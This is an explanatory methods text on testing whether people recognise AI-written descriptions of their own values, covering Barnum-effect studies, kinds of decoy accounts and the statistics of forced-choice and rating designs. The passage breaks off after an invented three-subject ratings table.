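# Decoy and sham-account controls in studies where people judge AI-written accounts of their values

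## Why a subject's approval of a value account proves little by itself

A value account is a written or charted description of what a particular person values. An AI system can produce one from an interview with that person or from their chat records. The system's builders can check the account by asking the person it describes, the subject, whether it is correct. If the subject says it is, that judgment is called an endorsement. Endorsements are easy to collect and usually plentiful, but they are weak evidence because people also approve of texts that flatter them or are true of nearly everyone. Researchers can guard against this by showing the subject rival texts, or decoys, alongside the real account to see whether the subject still prefers the real one.

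### How an AI system writes a value account

The system draws its account of a person's values from an interview or from chat logs. In an interview, it asks about topics such as decisions the person found hard or people they admire, and follows up on the answers. People in chat logs aren't trying to explain their values, so the system has to infer them from the advice they ask for and the suggestions they turn down. In both cases, a language model marks the passages that seem to reveal a value, names each value, merges the duplicates and selects the most important ones. The result may be a few paragraphs addressed to the subject or a chart with a score for each value.

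At each of these steps the model relies on a value theory, a set of general claims about what values are and how to recognize them. Suppose a woman tells the interviewer that she turned down a promotion to stay near her elderly father. If the designers think of values as ranked priorities, the system might record that she puts family above achievement. If they think of values as whatever a person pays attention to when a choice feels meaningful, it might record that she notices when someone needs company. If they trust only conduct, they would want to know how often she visits. The woman could reasonably accept any of these accounts.

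Several studies of value accounts use the Portrait Values Questionnaire, by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. He holds that people everywhere recognise the same ten basic values, including security, achievement and benevolence, but rank them differently. The questionnaire briefly describes people and something that matters to each of them, and respondents mark how much each person is like them.

Studies ask the subject mainly because there is no definitive record of a person's values to check an account against. Friends see only part of a person's life, and conduct takes months to observe and still needs interpreting. The subject is available and knows reasons that nobody else has heard. There is also an ethical motive, since people should have a say in any description of them that an AI system is going to act on. That motive holds even if endorsement turns out to be poor evidence of accuracy.

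In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024), a chatbot interviewed a representative sample of 500 Americans about how an AI model should respond to divisive questions, such as a request for advice about abortion. The chatbot wrote up what each person cared about as a short card, and 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process. That figure measures approval of the whole procedure rather than of the card itself. Participants also saw other people's cards, but they were asked to judge which value was wiser, so the study didn't test whether they could pick out their own card.

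People also approve of texts about themselves that were produced by unsound methods. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Divination by Prompt*, collected 23,340 comments on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform, under posts about fortune-telling with the language model DeepSeek. Among commenters who took a clear stance, opinion leaned towards the readings being accurate, and people often justified this by how well a reading fitted their life story. Fortunes differ from value accounts, but in both cases people check a text about themselves against what they remember, with no second text to compare.

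### Forer's identical sketches

In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Forer (1949) describes a night-club graphologist who argued that his work was scientific because his clients confirmed his readings. Forer suggested that a psychologist could do a reading blindfolded and get the same confirmation.

He then more or less did so. Thirty-nine students in his introductory psychology class filled in his Diagnostic Interest Blank, a questionnaire about hobbies, reading, personal characteristics and secret ambitions. A week later each student received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. Forer had them sit two seats apart so that nobody could see a neighbour's sheet, which aroused no suspicion because there was a quiz that day. Every sheet had the same thirteen statements, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself." Forer had taken most of them from a newsstand astrology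 book.

The students rated how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics, from 0 (poor) to 5 (perfect). Sixteen gave it a 5, eighteen a 4, four a 3 and one a 2, for a mean of 4.26. On average they marked 10.2 of the thirteen statements as true of themselves. The clinical psychologist Paul Meehl later proposed the name "Barnum effect", after the circus owner P. T. Barnum, for descriptions that seem to fit a patient "largely or wholly by virtue of their triviality" (quoted in SciTechDaily's *The Barnum Effect*, 2022). Psychologists now use the term for people's tendency to accept general personality descriptions as describing them in particular.

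A subject's high rating is weak evidence that an account captures something particular to them. An observation supports a claim to the extent that it is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Forer's sketch captured nothing particular to anyone, yet 34 of 39 students (87%) rated it 4 or 5. Even if every subject would give such a rating to an account that really was particular to them, the rating would be only about 1.15 times as likely (1/0.87) for that account as for a generic one. A researcher who started at even odds and then saw a rating of 4 or 5 should put the probability that the account is particular to its subject at 53%.

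That figure is probably too pessimistic for a typical AI system. Forer chose his statements to suit everybody, whereas a system that misreads a transcript will sometimes write something specific and wrong, and subjects may well object to it. But the approval rate alone doesn't show how closely a given system's accounts resemble Forer's sketch.

A subject's approval proves even less for a value account than for most descriptions of people. Forer observed that everyone has nearly every psychological trait to some degree, and that individuals differ in the relative importance of their traits. If Schwartz is right, the same is true of values. A language model could write the following from almost any interview, and almost any subject would approve it: "You care deeply about the people close to you. You try to be honest, even when it's hard, and while you value your independence you also want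 to contribute to something larger than yourself." An account becomes particular to a subject when it shows how they rank their values, such as when they would put kindness before honesty, but it is easy to write a warm and convincing page that never does this.

### Four causes of approval besides truth

Forer's experiment made one cause of approval famous, the generality of the statements. He called the students' acceptance "gullibility", which may be unfair. In their review, *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, Dickson and Kelly (1985) point out that people accept many of these statements because they do fit (most people are critical of themselves, for example) and because they have nothing to compare them with. Subjects can notice that the statements are trivial when asked. The review describes an experiment by Harris and Greene in which subjects rated Barnum texts as more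 accurate than feedback from a real personality inventory, but also as less individual. A researcher who asks only "is this accurate?" is therefore asking the question on which a generic text does best. Forer's statements also varied in generality. Of his 39 students, 38 accepted the one about self-criticism, but only 12 accepted that some of their aspirations were unrealistic. He concluded that a verdict on a whole sketch is more likely to mislead than verdicts on separate statements.

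Subjects may also approve of an account because it flatters them. Nearly every experiment in Dickson and Kelly's review that varied how favourable a text was found that subjects accepted the favourable version more readily. The one exception had judges score subjects' comments instead of asking subjects for a rating, and later studies that asked directly found the usual difference.

Lee (2024), in *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, extended this to AI. Lee recruited 300 people online and kept 238 after removing incomplete responses and failed attention checks. Participants gave their date, hour and place of birth, took a short personality test and played ten rounds of an investment game with $10,000 of virtual money. Lee told them to expect personalised predictions of their future investing from astrology, their personality profile and an AI model. In fact the predictions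 were fixed in advance. A randomly chosen half read that they invest by reason and can expect above-average returns, and the other half read that they invest on impulse and can expect below-average returns. Everyone saw one prediction attributed to each source, in random order, and rated it on 7-point scales for validity, personalisation, reliability and usefulness.

The favourable predictions scored significantly higher on all four. The difference in personalisation is the most informative for value accounts, because neither text had any connection to its reader and being kinder does not make a text more personal.

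Dickson and Kelly, drawing on earlier researchers, note that making a text more favourable can also make it true of more people. If most people are fairly sensible with money, the favourable prediction was more accurate in both of Lee's groups, and random assignment does not correct for that. This seems unlikely to explain the whole effect, because half of each prediction concerned returns relative to the average, and people cannot all beat the average. Favourability and general truth are even harder to separate in value accounts, because the vocabulary of values is mostly praise, so a list of things that everybody cares about also flatters the reader.

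Fluency has the least evidence behind it. The experiments in Dickson and Kelly's review varied the label, the favourability and whether the text was a computer printout or handwritten, but not the quality of the writing. The worry is still reasonable, because smooth prose gives a reader few occasions to object, and language models write smoothly even when their inferences are poor. An account may also echo phrases from the subject's own interview, and the subject may then mistake recognising the wording for recognising the values.

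The authority of the source, usually listed last, covers two things that have different effects: the claim that somebody made the text from the subject's own data, and the standing of whoever made it.

People tend to rate a description as more accurate when they are told it is based on information about them. In a 1974 experiment by C. R. Snyder, three groups rated the same "horoscope". According to SciTechDaily, those who had given the astrologer no birth information rated its accuracy at 3.24 on average, those who had given their month of birth at 3.76, and those who had given the full date at 4.38. Kaye, in *Valuing the Irrational*, reports the same means, on a scale from 1 to 5, but says the lowest group was told that the statements were generally true and the middle group that they were based on the year and month of birth. In both versions, the text stayed the same, and ratings rose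 as it appeared to draw on more of the subject's data. More testing does not always raise approval, however. Dickson and Kelly report that when Merrens and Richards gave people personality inventories of three different lengths, the shortest one got the best ratings for accuracy.

A more extreme case is an experiment by the astrology researcher Geoffrey Dean, described in Startup's (1984) thesis on astrology. Dean prepared birth charts with clear-cut interpretations and printed the opposite trait beside each one. Eleven subjects received their authentic chart and accepted, on average, 96% of its interpretations and 14% of the opposites. Another eleven received a chart that Dean had rearranged to mean, as nearly as he could manage, the reverse of their real one. They accepted 97% of its interpretations and 17% of the opposites. Subjects accepted or rejected the same trait depending on whether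 it was labelled as coming from their chart, even though they had been warned twice about errors of judgment. The groups were tiny and drawn from people with an interest in astrology, so the percentages would not carry over to ordinary subjects. But the result does rule out the idea that making an account specific is enough to stop subjects from accepting a false one.

The source's standing matters much less. In one comparison reviewed by Dickson and Kelly, subjects rated a Barnum text 4.05 on average when it came from an inexperienced student and 4.38 when it came from a psychologist, which the researchers took to show equal acceptance. *Acceptance of general personality interpretations* (Snyder, Larsen and Bloom, 1976) found no difference between psychological, graphological and astrological labels. Dickson and Kelly make one exception, for unfavourable texts, which people accept more readily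 from someone of high status. These studies predate language models by decades, and people may well see an AI system differently from a 1970s printout. Lee's results suggest that at least some of the old pattern persists and that some people are generous raters. Participants who believed the AI predictions also tended to believe the astrological ones, and a score for analytic thinking made no significant difference.

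For AI-written accounts, the claim that the account was derived from the subject personally is the more awkward of the two, because it is true. The subject has just spent an hour answering questions, or has handed over a year of chats, and knows that the account is based on that material. An honest study of value accounts therefore puts its subjects in the same condition in which Snyder's subjects gave their highest ratings.

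### The argument for decoys

All four causes raise a rating, as truth does, so no single rating can separate them from truth. Researchers can do so by adding a decoy that is equally general and flattering, reads as well and seems to come from the same data. The four causes should then raise the ratings of the decoy and the real account equally, and any remaining preference for the real one needs another explanation. The decoy might be a text made without the subject's data, another subject's account or an altered copy of the real one. Researchers then want to make the following argument.

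1. The subject prefers the real account to the decoys.
2. The real account and the decoys differ only in how well they fit the subject's values (the matching premise).
3. The subject can tell which account fits their values better (the self-knowledge premise).
4. So the real account fits the subject's values, or at least fits them better than the decoys do.
5. Recognition of the accounts supports the value theory that produced them (the theory premise).
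6. So the value theory gains support.

The first line is an observation. Lines 2, 3 and 5 carry the weight, and the rest of the text tests them.

Adding a decoy can give much stronger evidence than endorsement alone. A subject who cannot tell the real account from a single decoy will still pick it half the time. If a subject with a good account always picks it, one correct choice has a likelihood ratio of 2, compared with 1.15 for a high rating in Forer's classroom, and raises a researcher's confidence that the account is good from 50% to 67%. More decoys and more subjects strengthen the evidence. But the calculation assumes that a subject who cannot tell which account is real has a 50% chance of picking it, which is the matching premise in another form. If the decoy is a bit colder or clumsier than the real account, subjects will prefer the real one for the same reasons that Lee's participants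 preferred good news, and the researcher will have measured flattery.

Line 4 is also weaker than it may look, because an account can beat a bad decoy and still get a lot wrong.

Forer objected in 1949 that asking clients to confirm a description assumes that they can evaluate themselves objectively, and that they understand other people well enough to know what sets them apart. Decoys partly address the second assumption by supplying some of the comparison, but they don't address the first. A man who sincerely believes that he values candour, but avoids every difficult conversation, will choose the account that calls him candid over a decoy that does not. He would choose consistently and confidently, but his choice would show only what he thinks of himself.

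Researchers are most likely to overreach on the theory premise, and subjects overreach there too. Forer's students rated both the sketch and the questionnaire that had supposedly produced it, and 38 of the 39 gave the questionnaire a 4 or a 5. Students who accepted more of the sketch's statements tended to rate the sketch higher, but their ratings of the questionnaire were not significantly related to how many statements they accepted. The most critical student accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2, yet still gave the questionnaire a 4.

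Gonthier and Thomassin (2025), in *Getting Students Interested in Psychological Measurement by Experiencing the Barnum Effect*, found similar credulity in a much larger group, 2,269 psychology undergraduates from five cohorts. The students took a fake test online before their first course on psychological measurement. According to The Ghana Report's *Why You Might Not Want to Trust a Personality Test*, they had been told it was a validated, state-of-the-art instrument, although one part asked about life dreams such as being a hero or living forever. On average, they rated its effectiveness 3.59 on a scale from 0 to 5. Eighty-five percent rated the test above the neutral point, and 77% were willing to use it as future psychologists. These ratings are not directly comparable to Forer's 4.26 because they measure opinions of the test, not of a text's accuracy. But they do show how readily people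 extend their approval of a description to the method that produced it.

Even a sound recognition result would not show that the theory behind an account is correct. Forer noted that a correct prediction does not prove the propositions it came from, since contradictory propositions can yield the same prediction. The woman who turned down the promotion might pick her account out of a dozen decoys, but the system that wrote it might have treated her values as ranked priorities or as habits of attention. If both theories would produce the sentence "she puts her father before her career", her recognition of it gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

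## Kinds of decoy and what each can rule out

Every decoy differs from the real account in some way besides how well it fits the subject, so the choice of decoy determines which explanations of her preference a study can rule out.

The woman who turned down a promotion to stay near her elderly father, here called Nora, might also have told the interviewer about a close friend who was padding her expenses at work. In this example, Nora told the friend that this was theft, and they haven't spoken since. Her real account is a page long, but its core is one sentence: "You put your family before your career, and you would sooner tell a friend an unwelcome truth than keep the peace."

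### Eight decoys for one subject

A researcher could put any of these beside it:

- A generic account consists of statements that fit nearly everyone. "The people close to you matter a great deal, and you try to do the right thing even when it is difficult."
- A flattering sham praises the subject as highly as it plausibly can, without using her data. "You have unusual moral courage, and people trust you because you see what really matters."
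- A swapped account is the real account of another subject, made by the same procedure. "You finish what you start whatever it costs you, and you would sooner go without than owe anyone a favour."
- A random account describes a ranking of values that a computer drew by chance. "You put tradition before pleasure, and your own safety before learning anything new."
- An opposite account reverses the values in the real one. "You put your career before your family, and you would sooner keep the peace with a friend than tell her an unwelcome truth."
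- A near-miss account changes one or two priorities and leaves the rest alone. "You put your family before your career, and you would sooner keep the peace with a friend than tell her an unwelcome truth."
- A questionnaire account uses the subject's answers to a standard values questionnaire in place of her interview. "Caring for those close to you ranks highest among your values, and personal success ranks near the bottom."
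- A rival-theory account uses the same interview but a different value theory, here the idea that values are what a person pays attention to. "You notice when someone is coping alone, and when people are avoiding the thing that needs saying."

The first four decoys are sham accounts if the researcher tells Nora that they came from her interview. The others all draw on her data. The table shows what the researcher can conclude if Nora prefers her real account to each decoy.

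| Decoy | What her preference rules out | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | She approves equally of anything that is true of everyone | Livelier writing, praise, concrete detail, her own phrases |
| Flattering sham | She wants praise and nothing else | Concrete detail, her own phrases, praise tailored to her |
| Swapped | Generality, fluency, the system's usual warmth, the claim that the text came from her data | Events or phrases she remembers from the interview, praise tailored to her |
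| Random | Any definite ranking of values would satisfy her | An implausible mix of values in the decoy, her own phrases |
| Opposite | She did not read the texts or has no opinion about them | Nearly everything else, including a real account that is barely right |
| Near-miss | Style, remembered events and phrases, a merely rough resemblance | A clumsy edit, or a change that made the text less flattering |
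| Questionnaire | The interview added nothing for her beyond her ticked answers | Richer detail and better prose |
| Rival-theory | Any competent reading of the interview would suit her equally well | One theory's vocabulary is more familiar or more pleasant |

None of these decoys tests the self-knowledge premise. If Nora is wrong about herself, she will misjudge the decoys too.

### Generic and swapped accounts

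The generic account is the traditional decoy and the easiest to make, but it is a poor control for fluency. Somebody other than the system usually writes it, and it may come from an old experiment. Even if the same language model writes both accounts, the generic one cannot include concrete details, because they would not be true of everyone. Concrete details make prose much better to read, so Nora may prefer her own account because it is better written.

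A swapped account is written by the same system, using the same procedure, as the real one, so the two share the system's general style. Individual accounts still vary in quality, but this variation cancels over a whole study. Suppose two subjects, Nora and Tomas, each compare their own account with the other's, and Nora's is written well enough that anyone would rate it one point higher. On style alone, Nora rates her own account one point above his, and Tomas rates his own one point below hers, so their average preference for their own account is zero. With a generic decoy, the differences don't cancel, because every subject compares their account with the same text. If that text is dull enough to be rated one point lower, every subject shows a one-point preference for the real account, and recruiting more subjects only makes the mistaken result look more certain.

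Swapped accounts also control for generality, which generic accounts are meant to do. If a system writes vague accounts that fit everybody, Tomas's account will fit Nora as well as hers does, and she will pick hers no more often than chance. With swapped accounts, the researcher doesn't need to decide in advance what counts as generic.

A comparison with a generic account is also hard to interpret when the real account loses. Harris and Greene's students rated the generic text as more accurate than the real one, yet according to the abstract of *Students' Perception of Actual, Trivial, and Inaccurate Personality Feedback* (1984), they could also tell real, generic and reversed feedback apart on usefulness and on whether it told them anything new. So losing on accuracy alone doesn't show that the real account is poor. Generic accounts are still useful for gauging how generously a particular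 group of subjects rates, because the group's ratings can be compared with those researchers have collected for such texts since 1949.

A swapped account can't rule out that Nora recognizes her own account by something other than her values. If hers mentions an elderly father and Tomas's mentions a restaurant, she can pick hers from those details alone. Removing such details is part of making the texts a fair match, but some of her turns of phrase will probably remain after editing.

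### When a flattering sham is needed

Most experiments on flattery compare favourable and unfavourable texts without establishing which is true. In *Does self-serving bias cancel the Barnum Effect?*, Macdonald and Standing (2002) gave 27 people a personality test and then a list of positive, negative and neutral traits that the test had supposedly revealed. The participants rated how well each trait described them on a 7-point scale. They believed the positive traits more readily than the negative ones, and the researchers concluded that this self-serving bias was strong enough to cancel the usual Barnum effect. But the positive traits may also have been truer of the participants, and the experiment couldn't separate the effect of accuracy from that of flattery.

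Poškus (2014), in *A New Way of Looking at the Barnum Effect*, came closer by including real feedback. Students filled in a 240-item personality inventory, and 243 of them returned two or three weeks later for the results. Each received a sheet with their name and five statements, one for each of the "Big Five" traits (neuroticism, extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness). About a quarter got statements that matched their scores, and a second group got statements as far from their scores as possible. A third group got a flattering set describing them as calm, outgoing, open, agreeable and conscientious, and a fourth got a generic set describing them as near the average on every trait. All four sheets used the same format and stock of sentences, so neither style nor apparent source could explain a difference between the groups.

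The real, flattering and generic sheets each had a median accuracy rating of 6 out of 7, while the reversed sheet had a median of 5. Praise alone was enough for a text that took no account of the student to be rated as highly as one based on 240 of the student's own answers.

Students did not rate the flattering sheet above the real one, however, and their ratings of the flattering statements were related to their own traits. More conscientious students gave the statement about conscientiousness higher ratings (a rank correlation of 0.57), and more neurotic students gave the statement that they were calm lower ratings (−0.51). A flattering sham is partly true of some of the people who read it. If Nora chose hers over her real account, it might be because she likes praise or because she really is brave.

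The equal medians in this experiment show that a researcher who collects ratings one text at a time cannot tell an accurate account from a kind one. Students might still have chosen the real sheet from a pair, since each student saw only one sheet.

How much flattery matters also depends on what the researcher asks. Kwang and Swann (2010), in *Do People Embrace Praise Even When They Feel Unworthy?*, reviewed experiments that set people's wish for praise against their wish to be seen as they see themselves. Seih and colleagues (2013) summarise the findings by saying that people felt better after a positive evaluation even if they thought poorly of themselves, but their cognitive reactions favoured evaluations that agreed with their self-view. Ayduk and colleagues explain in *Consistency over flattery* that these cognitive reactions are perceptions of accuracy. So "which of these is more accurate?"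 is a safer question than "which of these do you feel represents you?", because the second prompts people to report their feelings.

It isn't a complete remedy. Most people think fairly well of their own values, so a compliment usually agrees with their self-view too, and both motives favor accepting it. The motives conflict only when a subject thinks badly of herself. If Nora believes she is harsh with her friends, she won't believe an account that praises her tact, so her response to it would help separate the two motives. Flattery probably has the most influence when the subject has no settled view. That may be why it worked so well on Lee's participants, who were reading predictions about their future investing. The advantage of favorable predictions did not depend significantly on whether they were attributed to AI, astrology or a personality profile. The praise was also modest. *Super-intelligence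 or Superstition?* (2024), which describes the same kind of experiment, gives an example that credits the reader with "a good grasp of your emotions" about money, and the researchers used the same sentence under all three labels.

Mixing in a little criticism does not make a text neutral either. In an early study by Sundberg, which Dickson and Kelly review, two judges counted the favourable and unfavourable statements in the personality descriptions that subjects had accepted most and least readily. Favourable statements outnumbered unfavourable ones by five to one in the most accepted descriptions and by two to one in the least accepted. Two other studies in the review found that people's willingness to accept a negative statement depended on the tone of the whole description. Researchers therefore have to compare how favourable whole accounts are, because counting the compliments in each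 would miss this effect. In an experiment by Mosher, people with a strong need for social approval accepted favourable descriptions more readily than others did, and unfavourable ones less readily. Nearly all of this evidence comes from students, and Hunt and Biggs (2011), in *Gullibility and Psychometrics*, concluded that employees may be less gullible about false descriptions than the literature suggests.

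These results suggest when a study needs a flattering sham. If the same system wrote all the accounts and outside readers find them about equally favourable, swapped accounts already control for praise and a flattering sham adds little. The sham becomes necessary when the real account is more favourable than the others. This can easily happen with swapped accounts if the subject's values are ones that people admire (a devoted daughter compared with a man who wants to be rich), and it nearly always happens with opposite accounts. The sham is also necessary when subjects rate each account on its own, as in Poškus's experiment, because nothing else in the study then shows how highly they would rate an account just for praising them.

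There is one kind of flattery that a flattering sham does not catch. A language model that has talked to Nora for an hour may have worked out which compliments she would most like to hear. If she wants to think of herself as fearless, her account may call her fearless. Tomas's account won't do that, and neither will a sham written without her data, so the real account could beat both by telling her what she wanted to hear. The remedy is a near-miss account that is kinder than the real one: "You put your family before your career, and you protect your friends' feelings even when it would be easier to speak your mind." This makes the same change as the ordinary near-miss account but presents it as a virtue. If Nora still chooses the version in which she tells unwelcome truths, her liking for praise is an unlikely reason, because it should have led her the other way. (Unless she is prouder of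 her bluntness than of her tact, which is worth asking her.)

### Opposite, random and near-miss accounts

An opposite account is the easiest decoy to beat, because it contradicts the real account at every point. Suppose Nora's account makes ten claims of the form "you put this before that", and she can judge each claim and chooses the account with more of them right. She rejects the opposite account if all ten claims are right, but also if only six are, because the opposite then gets four right. Any account with more than half its claims right beats its opposite. Choosing the real account therefore shows that Nora was paying attention and that the account doesn't get most of her priorities backwards.

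Even that much can matter, because people do not reliably object to a reversed text when they see it alone. The students in Poškus's study gave theirs a median rating of 5, above the midpoint of the scale. Losing to an opposite account would be alarming if the study was large enough to trust. Dickson and Kelly describe an experiment in which second-year students couldn't reliably tell their personality profile from its inverse, but it had only 17 students, and a second experiment with second-year students found some ability to tell them apart. Opposite accounts are best used to check that subjects are reading, and the system should get no credit for beating them.

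Suppose the researcher makes ten near-miss accounts, each reversing a different one of the ten claims, and compares each with the real account. A real account with all ten claims right wins every comparison, while one with six right wins six and loses the four in which the reversal corrected an error. Testing these two real accounts against their opposites did not distinguish them, but the near-miss comparisons do, and the losses also show which claims were wrong.

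Only near-miss accounts can measure how fine a subject's recognition is. Nora's account differs from Tomas's in dozens of ways, and any one of them might be enough for her to choose correctly, so her success doesn't show how small a difference she can detect. A near-miss account keeps the same wording, events and tone everywhere except at the change. A researcher can change three priorities, then two, then one, to find the point at which subjects can only guess. Ten comparisons would be too tiring for one subject, but different subjects can judge different changes.

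Random accounts offer a rougher version of the same measurement, since some of their claims will be close to the truth by chance and others far from it. Nordvik and Stokkan (2005), in *Måling av personlighet* ("Measuring personality"), describe an experiment by Andersen and Nordvik in which participants said how far they agreed with a randomly generated profile of their personality traits before taking the test that gave their real scores. They tended to agree more with the random scores that were closer to their real ones, so they were evidently judging the content, at least when the profile made a definite claim about each trait. However, a random account of someone's values can combine values that seldom go together, and a subject might reject it as implausible for anyone.

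A subject may fail to notice a near miss because she doesn't see that part of herself clearly, even if the account is good. Nordvik and Stokkan asked 40 psychology students to draw their own trait profiles before taking the test. The drawn and tested scores agreed well for neuroticism (a correlation of 0.76), but not at all for altruism (−0.15) or for a scale called "values", which concerns tolerance of other people's social and religious values (0.02). An earlier Lithuanian study by Poškus and colleagues, *Your NEO summary*, also found that agreement varied by trait. People's ratings of a statement that they were highly extraverted closely followed their extraversion scores (0.78), while ratings of the equivalent statement about openness were unrelated to openness (−0.06), possibly because of the translation. It is a little worrying that the students' self-ratings failed on altruism and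 tolerance, which are closely related to values. If a researcher reverses a priority that subjects can't see in themselves, the results will be at chance even when the account is good. It would help to ask subjects how sure they are about each priority, and to report near misses separately for the priorities they are sure and unsure about.

### Decoys that may also be true

The questionnaire account and the rival-theory account differ from the rest because the researcher has no reason to think them false. Nora might recognise herself in either. They test whether a particular ingredient of the real account was worth including.

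The questionnaire account tests what the interview adds. The interview takes an hour and the questionnaire a few minutes, and the system's builders presumably believe that the interview reveals something the questionnaire doesn't. If Nora is indifferent between the two accounts, then as far as she can tell, the interview added nothing. *AI and My Values* (2026) made a similar comparison using replies to questions instead of accounts. Its participants rated replies based on their questionnaire answers nearly as highly as replies based on about a month of chats. A preference for the interview account is harder to interpret, because an interview supplies anecdotes and a questionnaire supplies only numbers, so the researcher would have to write both accounts at the same level of detail.

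For the rival-theory account, the ingredient is the value theory. Researchers can compare theories directly, by showing Nora the ranked-priorities account beside the attention account, or indirectly, by giving each theory its own sham and seeing which theory's real accounts subjects can pick out. *Science versus the stars* (2008) used the indirect method on theories of personality. Fifty-two students tried to pick their true summary from a pair, once with summaries from a Big Five questionnaire and once with computer-generated astrological ones. They did better than chance with the questionnaire summaries but not with the astrological ones, although their accuracy ratings showed a Barnum effect for both. An advantage of the indirect method is that subjects never have to choose between two vocabularies, one of which may simply sound nicer. How far such a result supports the theory itself is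 a separate question.

### A small set that covers the main rivals

Each decoy in the table leaves something unexplained, so a study that uses only one doesn't prove much. Using several helps because an explanation for why people prefer their own account to one decoy often fails for another. Nora might prefer her account to a generic one because it is more fluent, but fluency cannot explain why she also prefers it to a swapped account written by the same system in the same style. She might prefer it to the swapped account because she remembers a phrase, but that cannot explain why she prefers it to a near miss that contains the same phrase.

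Several swapped accounts and a pair of near-miss accounts, one kinder than the real account and one less kind, are enough for most purposes. The swapped accounts can rule out generality, fluency, the system's habitual warmth and the belief that the text came from the subject's own data as explanations for the subject's judgment, provided that the researcher presents all the accounts in the same way. Several are better than one because a single swapped account might happen to come from someone very unlike the subject or almost identical to her. The near-miss accounts can rule out remembered events and phrases, and the kinder one can also rule out tailored praise.

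The two kinds of decoy should not appear in the same line-up. If Nora sees four accounts and two of them have nearly identical wording, she can guess that the real one is one of those two. If she sees the line-up first and the near misses later, she may choose the real account because she has already read it. The simplest solution is to give the line-up to some subjects and the near misses to others.

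Researchers need other decoys only when they want to make a further claim. If they say that the interview was worth the effort, they need a comparison account written from questionnaire answers. If they credit their value theory for the result, they need an account based on a rival theory. An account that describes the opposite of the subject's values is an easy way to catch subjects who aren't reading.

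The one good objection left is that a different flaw could explain each of Nora's successes. She might pick the real account over the swapped ones because she remembers a phrase, and over the near misses because the researcher's edits read awkwardly. The small set rules out any one of the main rival explanations acting alone, but it can't rule out a combination of them unless each comparison is well made.

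## How to measure whether subjects recognise their own account

After writing the decoys, the researcher has to choose how to test recognition. Subjects can rate each account, pick one from a line-up, or rate the accounts of everyone in the study. The choice matters because these methods can give different results for the same person.

### The rating gap

The simplest method is to have a subject rate her own account and several decoys, all unlabelled, and subtract the decoys' average rating from the rating of her own. If Nora gives her own account 6 out of 7 and three decoys 5, 4 and 3, her rating gap is 2 points. The subtraction removes the effect of generosity, because a subject who adds a point to every rating raises her own account's rating and the decoys' average equally.

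*AI and My Values* collected ratings that suit this method. Its participants read four unlabelled replies to each of five scenarios and rated each from 1 to 6 for how much it was "like me". They had not seen how the system would present their values, so they couldn't recognise a reply from an earlier viewing.

A gap alone doesn't show how good the subject thinks her account is. If Tomas gives his own account 3 and the decoys an average of 1, his gap is the same as Nora's, although he evidently thinks his account is poor. Researchers should therefore report the two averages as well as the gap. The top of the scale also limits how large the gap can be. Forer's students gave their identical sketches a mean of 4.26 out of 5, so even a perfect account could have beaten that sketch by only 0.74 points.

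The gap also includes the account's general appeal. With swapped accounts, this appeal cancels out across the whole study if each account serves as a decoy equally often, but it doesn't cancel out for an individual subject. Nora's gap of 2 might mean that her account fits her, or that anyone would have liked it.

### Picking one account out of several

In a forced choice, the subject sees her own account among *k* accounts in random order and picks the one she thinks describes her values most accurately. If the accounts give her no basis for choosing, she picks her own with probability 1/*k*. The method doesn't depend on how she uses a rating scale, and it makes her choose between accounts she would have rated equally.

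Suppose 20 subjects each try to pick their own account from a set of four. Guessing would produce five correct picks on average, but often a few more. If the subjects guess independently, the binomial distribution gives a 10.2% chance of eight or more correct picks and a 4.1% chance of nine or more. A researcher who wants no more than a 5% risk of mistaking luck for recognition (one-sided significance at 5%) therefore needs at least nine correct picks.

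A study can also miss real recognition. If subjects pick their own account half the time, a study of 20 people has about a 75% chance of reaching nine correct picks, so about one such study in four would miss the effect. A 50% rate would arise if only a third of subjects always recognised their account and the rest guessed, because a quarter of the guessers would be right by luck (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2). If only a fifth recognised theirs, the rate would be 40%, and a study of 20 people would have only a 40% chance of reaching nine correct picks. The researcher would need about 65 subjects for an 80% chance of detecting recognition at that level.

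A nonsignificant result from 20 people doesn't show much. If eight of them pick correctly, the result falls short of significance, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 19% to 64%. That range includes guessing, but it also includes a system that writes accounts most subjects would recognise as their own.

Longer line-ups help. The table assumes 20 subjects, of whom a third always recognise their account while the others guess.

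| Accounts in the line-up | Chance rate | Correct picks needed | Probability of reaching that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 15 | 30% |
| 4 | 25% | 9 | 75% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 6 | 90% |

Pairs are a poor choice because a subject who guesses will be right half the time. Chance is also a problem when judging a single subject's results over several pairs. *AI and My Values* gave each participant three blind comparisons between two charts of values, and someone who only guessed would get all three right one time in eight. Of the options in the table, eight accounts make a lucky guess least likely, but subjects would have to read eight pages, and tired subjects skim. Four or five accounts seem a sensible compromise.

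A forced choice loses information. Subjects get no credit for ranking their own account a close second, and they have to pick one even if they dislike all four. Researchers who tested psychics had the same problem when they asked clients to find their own reading among decoys. *Assessing the Content of Advice from Practitioners Claiming Paranormal Ability* (O'Keeffe, 2004) traces one remedy to a researcher named Stuart, who in 1942 had judges rank all the candidates so that a near miss earned partial credit. With this method, the researcher adds up the ranks that subjects gave their own accounts.

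Suppose that among the 20 subjects, seven rank their own account first, eight second, three third and two last. The ranks add up to 40, where guessing would give 50 on average, and the chance of guessers totalling 40 or less is about 3%. But the forced-choice test, which counts only first places, is far from significant, because guessers would get seven or more 21% of the time. O'Keeffe warns that different ways of scoring the same rankings can give conflicting results. A researcher should therefore commit to a scoring method before seeing the data, because afterwards she can usually find one that makes the system look good.

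A study can collect both ranks and ratings. In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (2026), 20 people ranked three AI-written responses to each scenario and also rated how appropriate each one was. One response used a profile that a language model had inferred from the person's communications, one used the person's own questionnaire answers, and one was generic. Participants could also add a short reason for their judgment. Such reasons take little effort to collect and may show that someone chose an account for an incidental detail, such as a mention of a dog.

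### When every subject rates every account

In a crossed design, each subject rates her own account and everybody else's, without being told whose is whose. Here are invented ratings from three subjects on a scale from 1 to 7, with each subject's rating of her own account in bold.

| | A's account | B's account | C's account | Subject's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject A | **7** | 6 | 5 | 6 |
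| Subject B | 6 | **6** | 3 | 5 |
| Subject C | 5 | 3 | **4** | 4 |
| Account's mean | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

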